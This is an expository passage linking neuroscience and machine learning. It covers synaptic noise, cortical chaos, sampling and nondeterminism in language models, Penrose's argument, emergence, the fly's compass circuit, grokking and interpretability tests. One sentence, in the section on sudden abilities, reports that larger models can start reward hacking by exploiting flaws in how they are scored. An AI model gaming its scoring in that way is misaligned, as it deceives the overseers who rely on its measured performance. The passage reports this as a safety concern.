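| 5 | 1.0 mV | 0.2% |

Physiologists can also estimate p and q from recordings if they know n. As *Model-Based Inference of Synaptic Transmission* explains, q is the variance divided by the mean, plus the mean divided by n. Here that is 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2 mV, and p follows from the mean. The model is a simplification. For example, it assumes that a site releases at most one vesicle per spike, which recent studies cited in *A Practical Guide to Using CV Analysis* call into question.

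Failure rates vary widely, and the amount of randomness depends on the brain's chemical state. *Adenosine A1 receptor activation mediates the developmental shift* reports that connections between large pyramidal cells in the cortex failed 7% of the time when immature and 24% when mature. Blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical the brain produces, reduced the mature rate to 5%, and strongly activating them raised it to 44%.

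Release probability also depends on where researchers measure it. For one type of pyramidal cell, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, give a release probability of about 50% in slices of brain tissue but an estimated 10% in the living animal. A synapse with five release sites would therefore lose 3% of signals in slices and 59% in the living animal. *A maximum of two readily releasable vesicles per docking site* describes a much more reliable synapse in the cerebellum, with four sites and a release probability of 0.86, measured with a drug present. By the binomial formula, such a synapse would fail completely only about once in 2,600 spikes.

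Many unreliable connections can together produce a reliable signal. In the five-site example, the standard deviation is 68% of the mean. If 100 such connections onto one cell are active together and vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is 7% of its mean. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, the brain's most dependable synapses are reliable because they combine many unreliable release sites.

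### The effect of one extra spike

Averaging would make chance unimportant if small errors stayed small, but a network can amplify them. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated by how much. They worked with anaesthetised rats, in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They injected tiny pulses of current into single pyramidal cells and counted how often a pulse produced an extra spike within 5 milliseconds. Each picocoulomb of charge raised the probability by 0.061. Earlier recordings had shown that a spike from one excitatory neuron delivers about 0.31 picocoulombs to each of its targets, so the probability that it makes a given target fire is

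0.061 × 0.31 ≈ 0.019

A neuron in this region has about 1,500 targets. Multiplying 1,500 by 0.019 gives about 28 ± 13 extra spikes for every original one. This number is calculated, since nobody has recorded all of a neuron's targets at once.

If each of the 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. This doesn't happen, because some of the extra spikes occur in inhibitory neurons and prevent other cells from firing. As extra and missing spikes accumulate, they increasingly cancel each other out, until new ones of both kinds appear at the same rate. By then the pattern of spikes is completely different from what it would have been, but the overall level of activity is about the same.

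London and colleagues tested the estimate by triggering single spikes in ten neurons, with 13,000 stimuli in all, while a probe with 16 recording sites picked up spikes from the surrounding cells. They had predicted that one spike would briefly raise the firing rate of nearby neurons by 0.04 to 0.08 spikes a second. They measured an increase of 0.03 to 0.065.

They concluded that the cortex probably relies on a rate code, in which the average firing rate of many neurons, rather than the exact timing of each spike, carries the information. They calculated that amplified disturbances add 2.2 to 4.5 mV of meaningless variation to a neuron's voltage. Only a large, fast jump in voltage could produce a precisely timed spike despite this noise. In their recordings, jumps large and fast enough for one-millisecond precision occurred about once every three hours per neuron.

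The University of Cambridge's engineering exam *Control & Computation in Living Systems* (2025) reprints the paper and includes a question on whether this argument is sound. One possible weakness is that the animals were anaesthetised, since large voltage jumps may be more common in awake animals. London and colleagues limited their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and more complex processing, because other researchers had found millisecond timing in responses to rapidly changing stimuli.

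Neurons do respond precisely in mice that are using their whiskers. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than 70% of spikes in one layer of the same region came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as possible. Some variation is unavoidable because a neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike. A cell that averages 0.3 spikes per touch must fire on some touches and not on others, which gives a variance of at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If its spikes followed a Poisson process, occurring independently at random, the variance would be 0.3.

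Simulations suggest how a brain can be sensitive to small disturbances and still respond precisely. Nolte and colleagues used a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation, then restarted it twice from there with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in two unrelated runs. They then made every random process follow a fixed sequence and added a single spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. The same happened after a pulse of current so small that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The network is therefore chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until they change the whole pattern of activity. But input like that from the senses briefly overrode the chaos, and some neurons fired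 at nearly the same millisecond in every run.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the variability in living cortex comes from random neurotransmitter release. Moreno-Bote (2014), in *Poisson-Like Spiking in Circuits with Probabilistic Synapses*, found that random release was enough to make simulated networks as variable as a Poisson process, which roughly matches many recordings from cortex. Nolte and colleagues found that most neurons' spike counts varied far less in their model, and they suggest that the rest of the variability in recordings comes from outside the local circuit.

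### Matching the distribution of responses

If researchers could return a brain to exactly the same state and show it the same picture again, its neurons would soon fire in a different sequence. A model may therefore still be accurate even if it doesn't reproduce one recorded sequence spike for spike. The fair test is to present the same input many times to both the brain and the model and compare how often each response occurs.

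A model can match a connection's average response and still wrongly predict when the receiving cell fires. A model of the five-site connection could add exactly 0.3 mV for every spike, much as the fly model by Shiu and colleagues adds a fixed amount per synapse. This would match the real connection's mean, although the real connection never produces a response of 0.3 mV. If the receiving cell were 0.5 mV below its threshold, the real connection would make it fire 16% of the time, but the modelled one would never make it fire.

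The model must also capture how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons each fire on half of all trials, and a third fires only when both do. If the first two vary independently, the third fires on a quarter of the trials. If they always fire together, it fires on half. A model could therefore match how often each of the first two neurons fires and still be wrong about the third by a factor of two.

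Measuring these distributions takes many repetitions. An estimate of the 17% failure rate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points after 100 spikes and by about 2 after 400. Meanwhile, the animal tires, loses interest or moves its whiskers differently, so Hires and colleagues had to track behaviour closely to separate such changes from noise inside the brain. Modellers who treat all variation as chance may build in randomness that the brain doesn't have.

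### Sampling from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each possible next token it calculates a score, z, using only its parameters and the text so far. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

This is the formula that attention uses, with one addition, the temperature T, which the user or developer can choose. Suppose only three tokens are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0:

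| Score | e^z | Probability at T = 1 | e^(z/0.5) | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 54.60 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 7.39 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.00 | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature T doubles the gaps between the scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the program just picks the highest-scoring token.

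The process is random only when the program draws a token according to these probabilities. Even then, the random numbers normally come from a formula with a starting value, called a seed, and reusing the seed repeats the draws. In a brain, synapses fail at random throughout the computation, and nobody can reproduce the same pattern of failures.

An engineer can therefore read the 66.5% from a single run, while a physiologist needs hundreds of trials to estimate a failure rate of 17%. This advantage shrinks for longer outputs. The model uses each chosen token to calculate the next scores, so one early choice can alter everything that follows, much as one extra spike can. With only two plausible options at each step, there are 2^1000 possible replies of 1,000 tokens. To learn how often a model gives dangerous advice, for example, researchers have to collect many replies and count the dangerous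 ones.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, responded 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The 1,000 replies included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

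The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher.

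Thinking Machines found that the changing order isn't mainly caused by a graphics chip's many processors finishing their shares of the work at unpredictable times, although this is a common explanation. This is because the programs that run language models are usually written so that the finishing order doesn't matter. The company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip and got identical results each time.

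The variation comes mainly from other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. To make the best use of the chip, the program divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Anyone who knew all the requests could in principle predict the result exactly, but the variation looks random to a user, who can't see the other requests.

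Thinking Machines removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 replies in a separate test with a smaller model, though the company had put little effort into making it fast. Researchers who want to study a language model's internal workings can therefore repeat a run exactly if they accept the slower speed.

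### The argument that brains are not computable

A program can imitate random events if it can calculate their probabilities. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding involves something no computer can calculate. His argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of mathematical rules that a computer could apply, that covers basic arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that such rules can't prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so must be doing something other than following those rules. He concludes that, because this holds for every such set of rules, no program could fully reproduce the mathematician's understanding.

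The usual objection is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are free of contradictions. A mathematician may know this about a short list of rules, but a program that reproduced a whole human mind would be enormously complicated, and the person it described might be unable to check it. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, so the rules behind their thinking may contain contradictions. Gödel's theorem is therefore compatible with a human mind being a program, as long as that mind can't prove that its own rules are free of contradictions.

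Penrose also needs a physical process in the brain that no computer can imitate. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it occurs in microtubules, the hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, proteins in a microtubule enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two different shapes, and then settle into one of them in a way that influences thought. For Penrose's argument to work, this last step must be non-computable. It would not be enough for the brain to be an ordinary quantum computer, because a conventional computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, although it may take far longer.

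A superposition lasts only until something in its surroundings registers which state the system is in, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long that would take in a brain. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane. The superposition would end as soon as any one of them collided with a neighbouring ion or water molecule, so it would last only about 10^−20 seconds. For a disturbance travelling along a microtubule, he estimated 10^−13 seconds. Brain activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer, so Tegmark concluded that classical models of neurons are adequate.

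Penrose's supporters replied that this calculation was about the wrong process. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing. But they point out that Tegmark's microtubule estimate involves a disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas in the Penrose–Hameroff theory the atomic nuclei in each protein shift by about a ten-millionth of that distance. With this and other corrections, they calculated that a superposition would last 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. When they also assumed that ordered water and a gel of protein fibres shield the microtubules, their estimate rose to 10^−2 to 10^−1 seconds, long enough to matter for neurons.

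They also objected that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper that also finds problems with the Penrose–Hameroff theory, says that this criticism gets the temperature range wrong. Another reply, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), which reuses Tegmark's title, defends a separate quantum theory of the mind that depends on decoherence, so Tegmark's estimate is not an argument against it.

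The two sides' estimates of how long superpositions last in microtubules differ by a factor of up to a trillion, and both are calculated rather than measured in living neurons. Even if the longest estimates are right, Penrose's supporters would still have to show that the superpositions affect when neurons fire, and that the effect is non-computable. If quantum events only make transmitter release more random, a modeller can represent them with random numbers.

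The objection could therefore still be right, but there is little evidence for it, and it doesn't identify anything specific that modellers could add to a model. When researchers have traced errors in their fly models to a likely cause, the cause has been ordinary, such as a missing electrical connection or a simulated brain that had no activity until it was stimulated.

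## Behaviour that no single part shows

Penrose thought that a brain does something no program could reproduce. A more common worry is that some behaviour belongs only to the whole brain or network, so even perfect knowledge of the parts would not explain it. Scientists and philosophers call such behaviour emergent, but they use the word in two senses, and only one of them would prevent researchers from building a working model.

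### Weak and strong emergence

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the parts' rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation. One of his examples is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive.

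Suppose three living cells form a row. Each end cell has one living neighbour and dies, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells just above and below the middle have three living neighbours each and come alive, so the row becomes a column. The next step turns it back into a row. Because the pattern repeats every two steps, we can tell that it will be a row after a million steps without working through them all.

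The R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, has no known shortcut of this kind. It spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, which are groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. People had to run it to find out whether it grows forever, and it settled down after 1,103 steps. Under Bedau's definition, even an infinitely fast calculator would have to go through the steps to work out a weakly emergent property, so the definition does not depend on human limitations.

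Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the rules for the parts, which is a looser definition than Bedau's. A lone glider qualifies because few people would guess from the rules that it exists. It is a poor example of weak emergence in Bedau's sense, since its position a million steps ahead is easy to calculate. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truth about it from the truth about the parts, even in principle.

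If a brain's behaviour were strongly emergent, neurons in certain large arrangements would do things that do not follow from the laws governing their parts. A modeller with a perfect map, every physiological quantity and an unlimited computer would still predict the brain's behaviour wrongly. In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), an earlier version of the same work, Chalmers finds strong emergence coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it. He thinks it is most likely to occur in quantum measurement. Bedau calls strongly emergent powers "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that philosophers who defend them kept citing the same few papers, which were about 25 years old.

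Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. In his view, extra laws of nature link brain states to experiences. If these laws have no effect on the neurons, this kind of strong emergence would not stop a model from predicting every spike and every movement, though the model would still leave experience unexplained.

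The behaviour of an artificial network cannot be strongly emergent, because anyone who has the network can derive every output by running it. It can be weakly emergent, meaning that no explanation of it is much shorter than the run itself. But a system that people understand only by simulating it may still have a simpler explanation. Bedau points out that the detail in a simulation can hide such an explanation. Researchers have found simpler explanations for a circuit in the fly's brain and for a small artificial network.

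### The fly's compass

The bump of activity that represents a fly's heading forms in a group of cells called E-PG or compass neurons. Their branches divide a doughnut-shaped part of the brain into wedges, and each wedge stands for one direction. At any moment, neurons in a few neighbouring wedges are active and the rest are nearly silent. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. No single neuron represents the heading, since each one only becomes more or less active.

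Theorists had proposed such a circuit, called a ring attractor, decades before anyone found one. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another, and neurons with different ones inhibit one another. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, give equations for a ring of any size. With six neurons, 60 degrees apart, and one suitable choice of constants, each neuron's activity r settles where

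r = max(0, 2 + the sum of w × r over all six neurons)

w = (4 cos Δ − 1) / 6

Here Δ is the angle between two neurons' preferred directions, and the constant 2 is a steady input to every neuron. The weight w is 0.5 from a neuron to itself, 0.17 to its neighbours, −0.5 to the neurons 120 degrees away and −0.83 to the one opposite. The table shows three of the patterns this ring can hold.

| Heading | 0° neuron | 60° neuron | 120° neuron | 180° neuron | 240° neuron | 300° neuron |
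|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 76° | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the 60° neuron receives 2 from the steady input, 3 from itself and 0.5 from each neighbour. The total is 6, which equals its present activity, so its activity doesn't change. The opposite neuron, at 240°, receives 2 − 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −6 and stays silent. A second bump could start there only with more than 6 units of extra input, so the ring normally holds one heading at a time.

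The ring can also hold the headings in between, but only because the 4 in the formula is exactly right. Noorman and colleagues found that a ring of N neurons has N − 3 values that work. For six neurons, they are 2.4, 4 and 12. With 3 or 6 instead, the bump slides towards one of a few resting positions and fails to follow slow turns. With a value that works, a small ring can be as precise as a large one, but it is more sensitive to noise and to errors in its connections.

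Two other sets of neurons move the bump, one for each direction of turning. They receive the current heading from the compass neurons and a signal for how fast the fly is turning, then send activity back to the ring, shifted slightly to one side. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how this loop lets the bump follow a walking fly's turns in complete darkness.

### Creating a false heading

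Kim, Rouault and colleagues (*Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, 2017) tested whether the compass works like this by giving flies a false heading. They engineered the compass neurons to glow when active and to respond to a laser. They then held each fly in place while it flew in front of a display that moved as it tried to turn.

When the team aimed the laser at a different part of the ring, a second bump appeared and the original faded. After they switched the laser off, the new bump settled at a normal strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. The compass neurons are therefore part of the mechanism that holds the heading. If they had only displayed a heading stored elsewhere, the original bump should have come back.

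The slow drift also ruled out a simpler circuit, in which every neuron suppresses all the others and the most active one wins. The bump in such a circuit would sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

Kim and colleagues tested how wide the excitation is by lighting one spot and then another, either 90 or 180 degrees away, and measuring the laser power needed to make the bump jump. A longer jump needs a stronger input in a ring with cosine-shaped connections, like the one in the example, but not in a ring with narrow excitation and inhibition that is equally strong everywhere else. The flies needed about the same power for both distances, which favours narrow excitation. Vivek Jayaraman, who led the laboratory, called the compass "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

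Kim and colleagues inferred these connections from activity. *The Neuroanatomical Ultrastructure and Function of a Biological Ring Attractor* (2020) then reported that electron microscopy showed the wiring patterns theorists had proposed for maintaining the bump in darkness and moving it when the fly turns.

The real wiring is much less regular than a theorist's ring, though, and Noorman's result suggests that a small ring has to be precise. In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) asked whether the measured wiring could still work. They took the raw connectome and used training to estimate what it leaves out, including synapse strengths and the neurons' thresholds and time constants. They fitted these quantities for whole cell types, which left little freedom to repair individual connections. The resulting model held a bump at any heading and moved it correctly over a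 range of turning speeds.

The compass dynamics therefore depend on a few fitted quantities as well as the wiring. The team also knew in advance what the circuit should do. Fitting alone probably did not produce the result, since Liu found that this wiring outperformed shuffled versions under each kind of tuning tested. Errors in the map are another concern. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that tracings of this circuit can differ as much as the circuit itself differs between flies, and that the differences between tracings can break trained models.

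Some details also remain open, because theorists have found three versions of the ring that match the recorded compass neurons but predict different activity in the inhibitory neurons. Even so, the explanation meets the standard that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman, since someone who knows only that the circuit combines local excitation with broad inhibition can predict, without running a simulation, that a strong enough second bump will erase the first.

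### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add as if on a clock with 113 hours. They then worked out the method one of the networks had learned.

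The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does not store the angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

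sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to be added and w is the angle for one step. The correct answer scores highest, but wrong answers can come close. The network studied in detail used five values of w, equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns divided by 113. With only the first, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five weighted equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 and the correct answer scores 5.

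Several results support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single w, and replacing their activations with the formula's values did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This last result is hard to explain if the network mainly uses some other method.

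### Sudden improvement during training

The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

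1. **Memorization**, up to about pass 1,400. The network learned the training examples individually and made no use of the five frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. The trigonometric method gradually took over on the training examples, but performance on unseen sums hardly changed.
3. **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. The memorized answers faded, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improved.

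Training included weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorizing does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never moved from memorizing to generalizing. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the process as a competition between circuits that memorize and circuits that generalize.

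The jump therefore had a gradual cause that the usual measurements missed. But Nanda and colleagues could track that cause only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would happen.

### Later work on modular arithmetic

Nanda's account is well supported for the networks the team examined, but other networks learn modular addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, and that some simple networks without attention use every available frequency instead of a handful. It also proposes a more abstract algorithm that all of these networks share. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that networks without attention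 can also use methods that don't rely on the trigonometric identities.

The same method appears in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that received two numbers as pictures and had to draw their sum. The generator also combined periodic features through trigonometric identities.

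Multiplication took longer to explain. Networks learned it just as well, but when researchers looked for a few important frequencies, they found that the networks used nearly all frequencies. Some concluded that the networks multiplied by a different method that was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the result to the way researchers analysed the networks. They had listed the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition, but multiplication needs a different order.

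On a clock with seven hours, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Counting from zero, 2 is in position 2 and 6 is in position 3. These positions add up to 5, and the number in position 5 is 5. This is the product of 2 and 6 on the seven-hour clock, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The reordering therefore turns multiplication into addition on a clock with six positions. Once the numbers are in this order, the network again shows a small set of frequencies.

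A simple network can therefore look unreadable. That gives some hope for networks nobody has explained yet, but the researchers needed to know the mathematics of multiplication to find the right order.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Language models also seem to gain some abilities abruptly as developers make them larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected many tests on which models scored at about chance level up to a certain size and then improved sharply. This is a third meaning of "emergent", which concerns growth in size rather than the relation between parts and whole.

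Unpredictable jumps would be a safety problem because a developer could find one model harmless in testing, then train a slightly larger one with a dangerous ability. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that adding as little as 30% more parameters can lead to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its performance is scored.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring can create the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability p^10:

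| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changes the score in the second column, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the score from 11% to 35%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 0.1% has a 91% chance of getting all the questions wrong on a 100-question test, so it appears to lack the ability.

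Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models, giving partial credit for answers with only some digits wrong. The sharp jumps became steady improvement. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

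This is a strong argument that many reported jumps are weak evidence of what changed inside the models. The jumps still matter, because people often need the whole answer. A ten-step computer program with one wrong step may be useless, so a user would notice the change from 11% to 35%. Partial credit lets developers see the change coming, but only if they know in advance which steps a task requires.

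The argument also does not cover every jump. In modular addition, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's loss on unseen sums, which gives partial credit based on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The loss stayed flat while the circuit formed, then dropped suddenly as accuracy jumped. Measurements based on the mechanism gave warning of the jump, but this smoother score did not. The result comes from training one small network, though, and it is uncertain how often larger models gain abilities in the same way.

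Chance in training is another possible cause. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many networks of each size from different random starting values. On some tasks, a network tended to either succeed or fail, with few results in between, and the odds of success changed gradually with size. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 10%, and increasing the size raises the share of successes from 30% to 70%. The average score then rises from 34% to 66%, but someone who trains only one network of each size may see a leap from 10% to 90%. Developers rarely train a very large model more than once, so they could easily mistake a chance result for a threshold.

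### From small circuits to large ones

The fly's compass and the modular-addition network are both small, and researchers studied each for a single task. Both tasks also have a symmetry that researchers knew in advance. Turning a fly by 10 degrees changes its heading in the same way whichever direction it starts from, and adding 1 moves the hand of a clock by the same amount from any hour. A circle has the same symmetry, so researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and they found a circle in both cases.

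Researchers have less to guide them in large systems. They know of no comparable symmetry for writing an essay or recognizing a friend. A language model also performs many tasks with overlapping parts, so its circuits are harder to isolate. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures of progress work only for small networks on this one task. They think that doing the same for larger models will require automated methods, and measures that don't depend on the task.

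Some findings are encouraging. Kim and colleagues note that local excitation with long-range inhibition occurs in many brain areas and many kinds of animal, so what researchers learn from the fly may help them elsewhere. Mammals also have head-direction neurons, and their combined activity appears to move around a ring, though nobody has yet been able to measure how these neurons connect. In language models, attribution graphs have revealed recognizable steps behind some answers.

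## Testing explanation methods where the answer can be checked

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers share many methods. They plot how strongly one part responds to different inputs (a tuning curve), remove parts to see what changes (ablation), try to predict facts about the input from the activity (decoding), and analyse the network as a graph of nodes and links. With the fly's compass and the modular-addition network, researchers could compare their results with a clear theory. Usually nobody knows the right explanation, so a method could return a wrong one without anyone noticing. Several groups have therefore tried the methods on systems people already understood.

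### A radio and a microprocessor

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio that has about a hundred parts. They would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that removing the wire to a long metal rod stops the music, and would name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory would show that some radios don't need the rod but do need a graphite object (presumably a second antenna). The laboratories would argue until somebody found the switch that selects between the rod and the graphite object.

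This research would help if a part had visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because a part's appearance and connections don't show how it is set. A wiring map of a brain likewise leaves out physiological quantities. Lazebnik thought biologists needed a precise language like the engineer's circuit diagram, which gives each part's value as well as its connections.

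*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a test like this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in near-identical form, the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. Because every transistor follows the same known rule, this wiring map was enough to build a simulation that runs the original games.

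Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in simulation for ten seconds each and recorded every transistor. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the games only started up. They then treated the recordings as if they came from a brain.

Engineering students learn the correct explanation of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good explanation method should reveal at least part of this hierarchy.

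| Method | What it returned | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Disabling transistors one at a time | 186 that only one game needed | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Tuning curves | A few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
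| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs, strong across the whole group | Simple interactions can produce this pattern, which also occurs in brains |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between regions | A mixture of true and false influences | The true flow of signals between the regions |
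| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real but explain little of the computation |

Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity, compared with using only the second region's own past. The test correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds results. But in Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

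Some other results were partly right too. One wiring group contained the transistors that store information, and another contained those that control the arithmetic unit. Still, nobody could have worked out from the whole table that the chip follows a list of instructions.

### Why disabling one transistor misleads

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that stopped all three games, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one. Almost all the others made no difference. Someone who took the 186 at face value might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specifically for running Donkey Kong.

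An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose one transistor carries a 1 into the next column when an adder sums two binary numbers. At startup, game A computes 2 + 1 (10 + 01 in binary), which needs no carry, and game B computes 3 + 1 (11 + 01), which does. Without the transistor, A still gets 3, but B gets 2 instead of 4 and crashes. The experimenter finds that only B needs the transistor, although its function isn't specific to B. The result also doesn't show whether a third game would need it.

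Single lesions can also miss parts that back each other up, because disabling either one alone changes nothing and both look unnecessary. The results also depend on the kind of lesion. A transistor stuck on may send false signals through the chip, so forcing the transistors off could have produced a different list.

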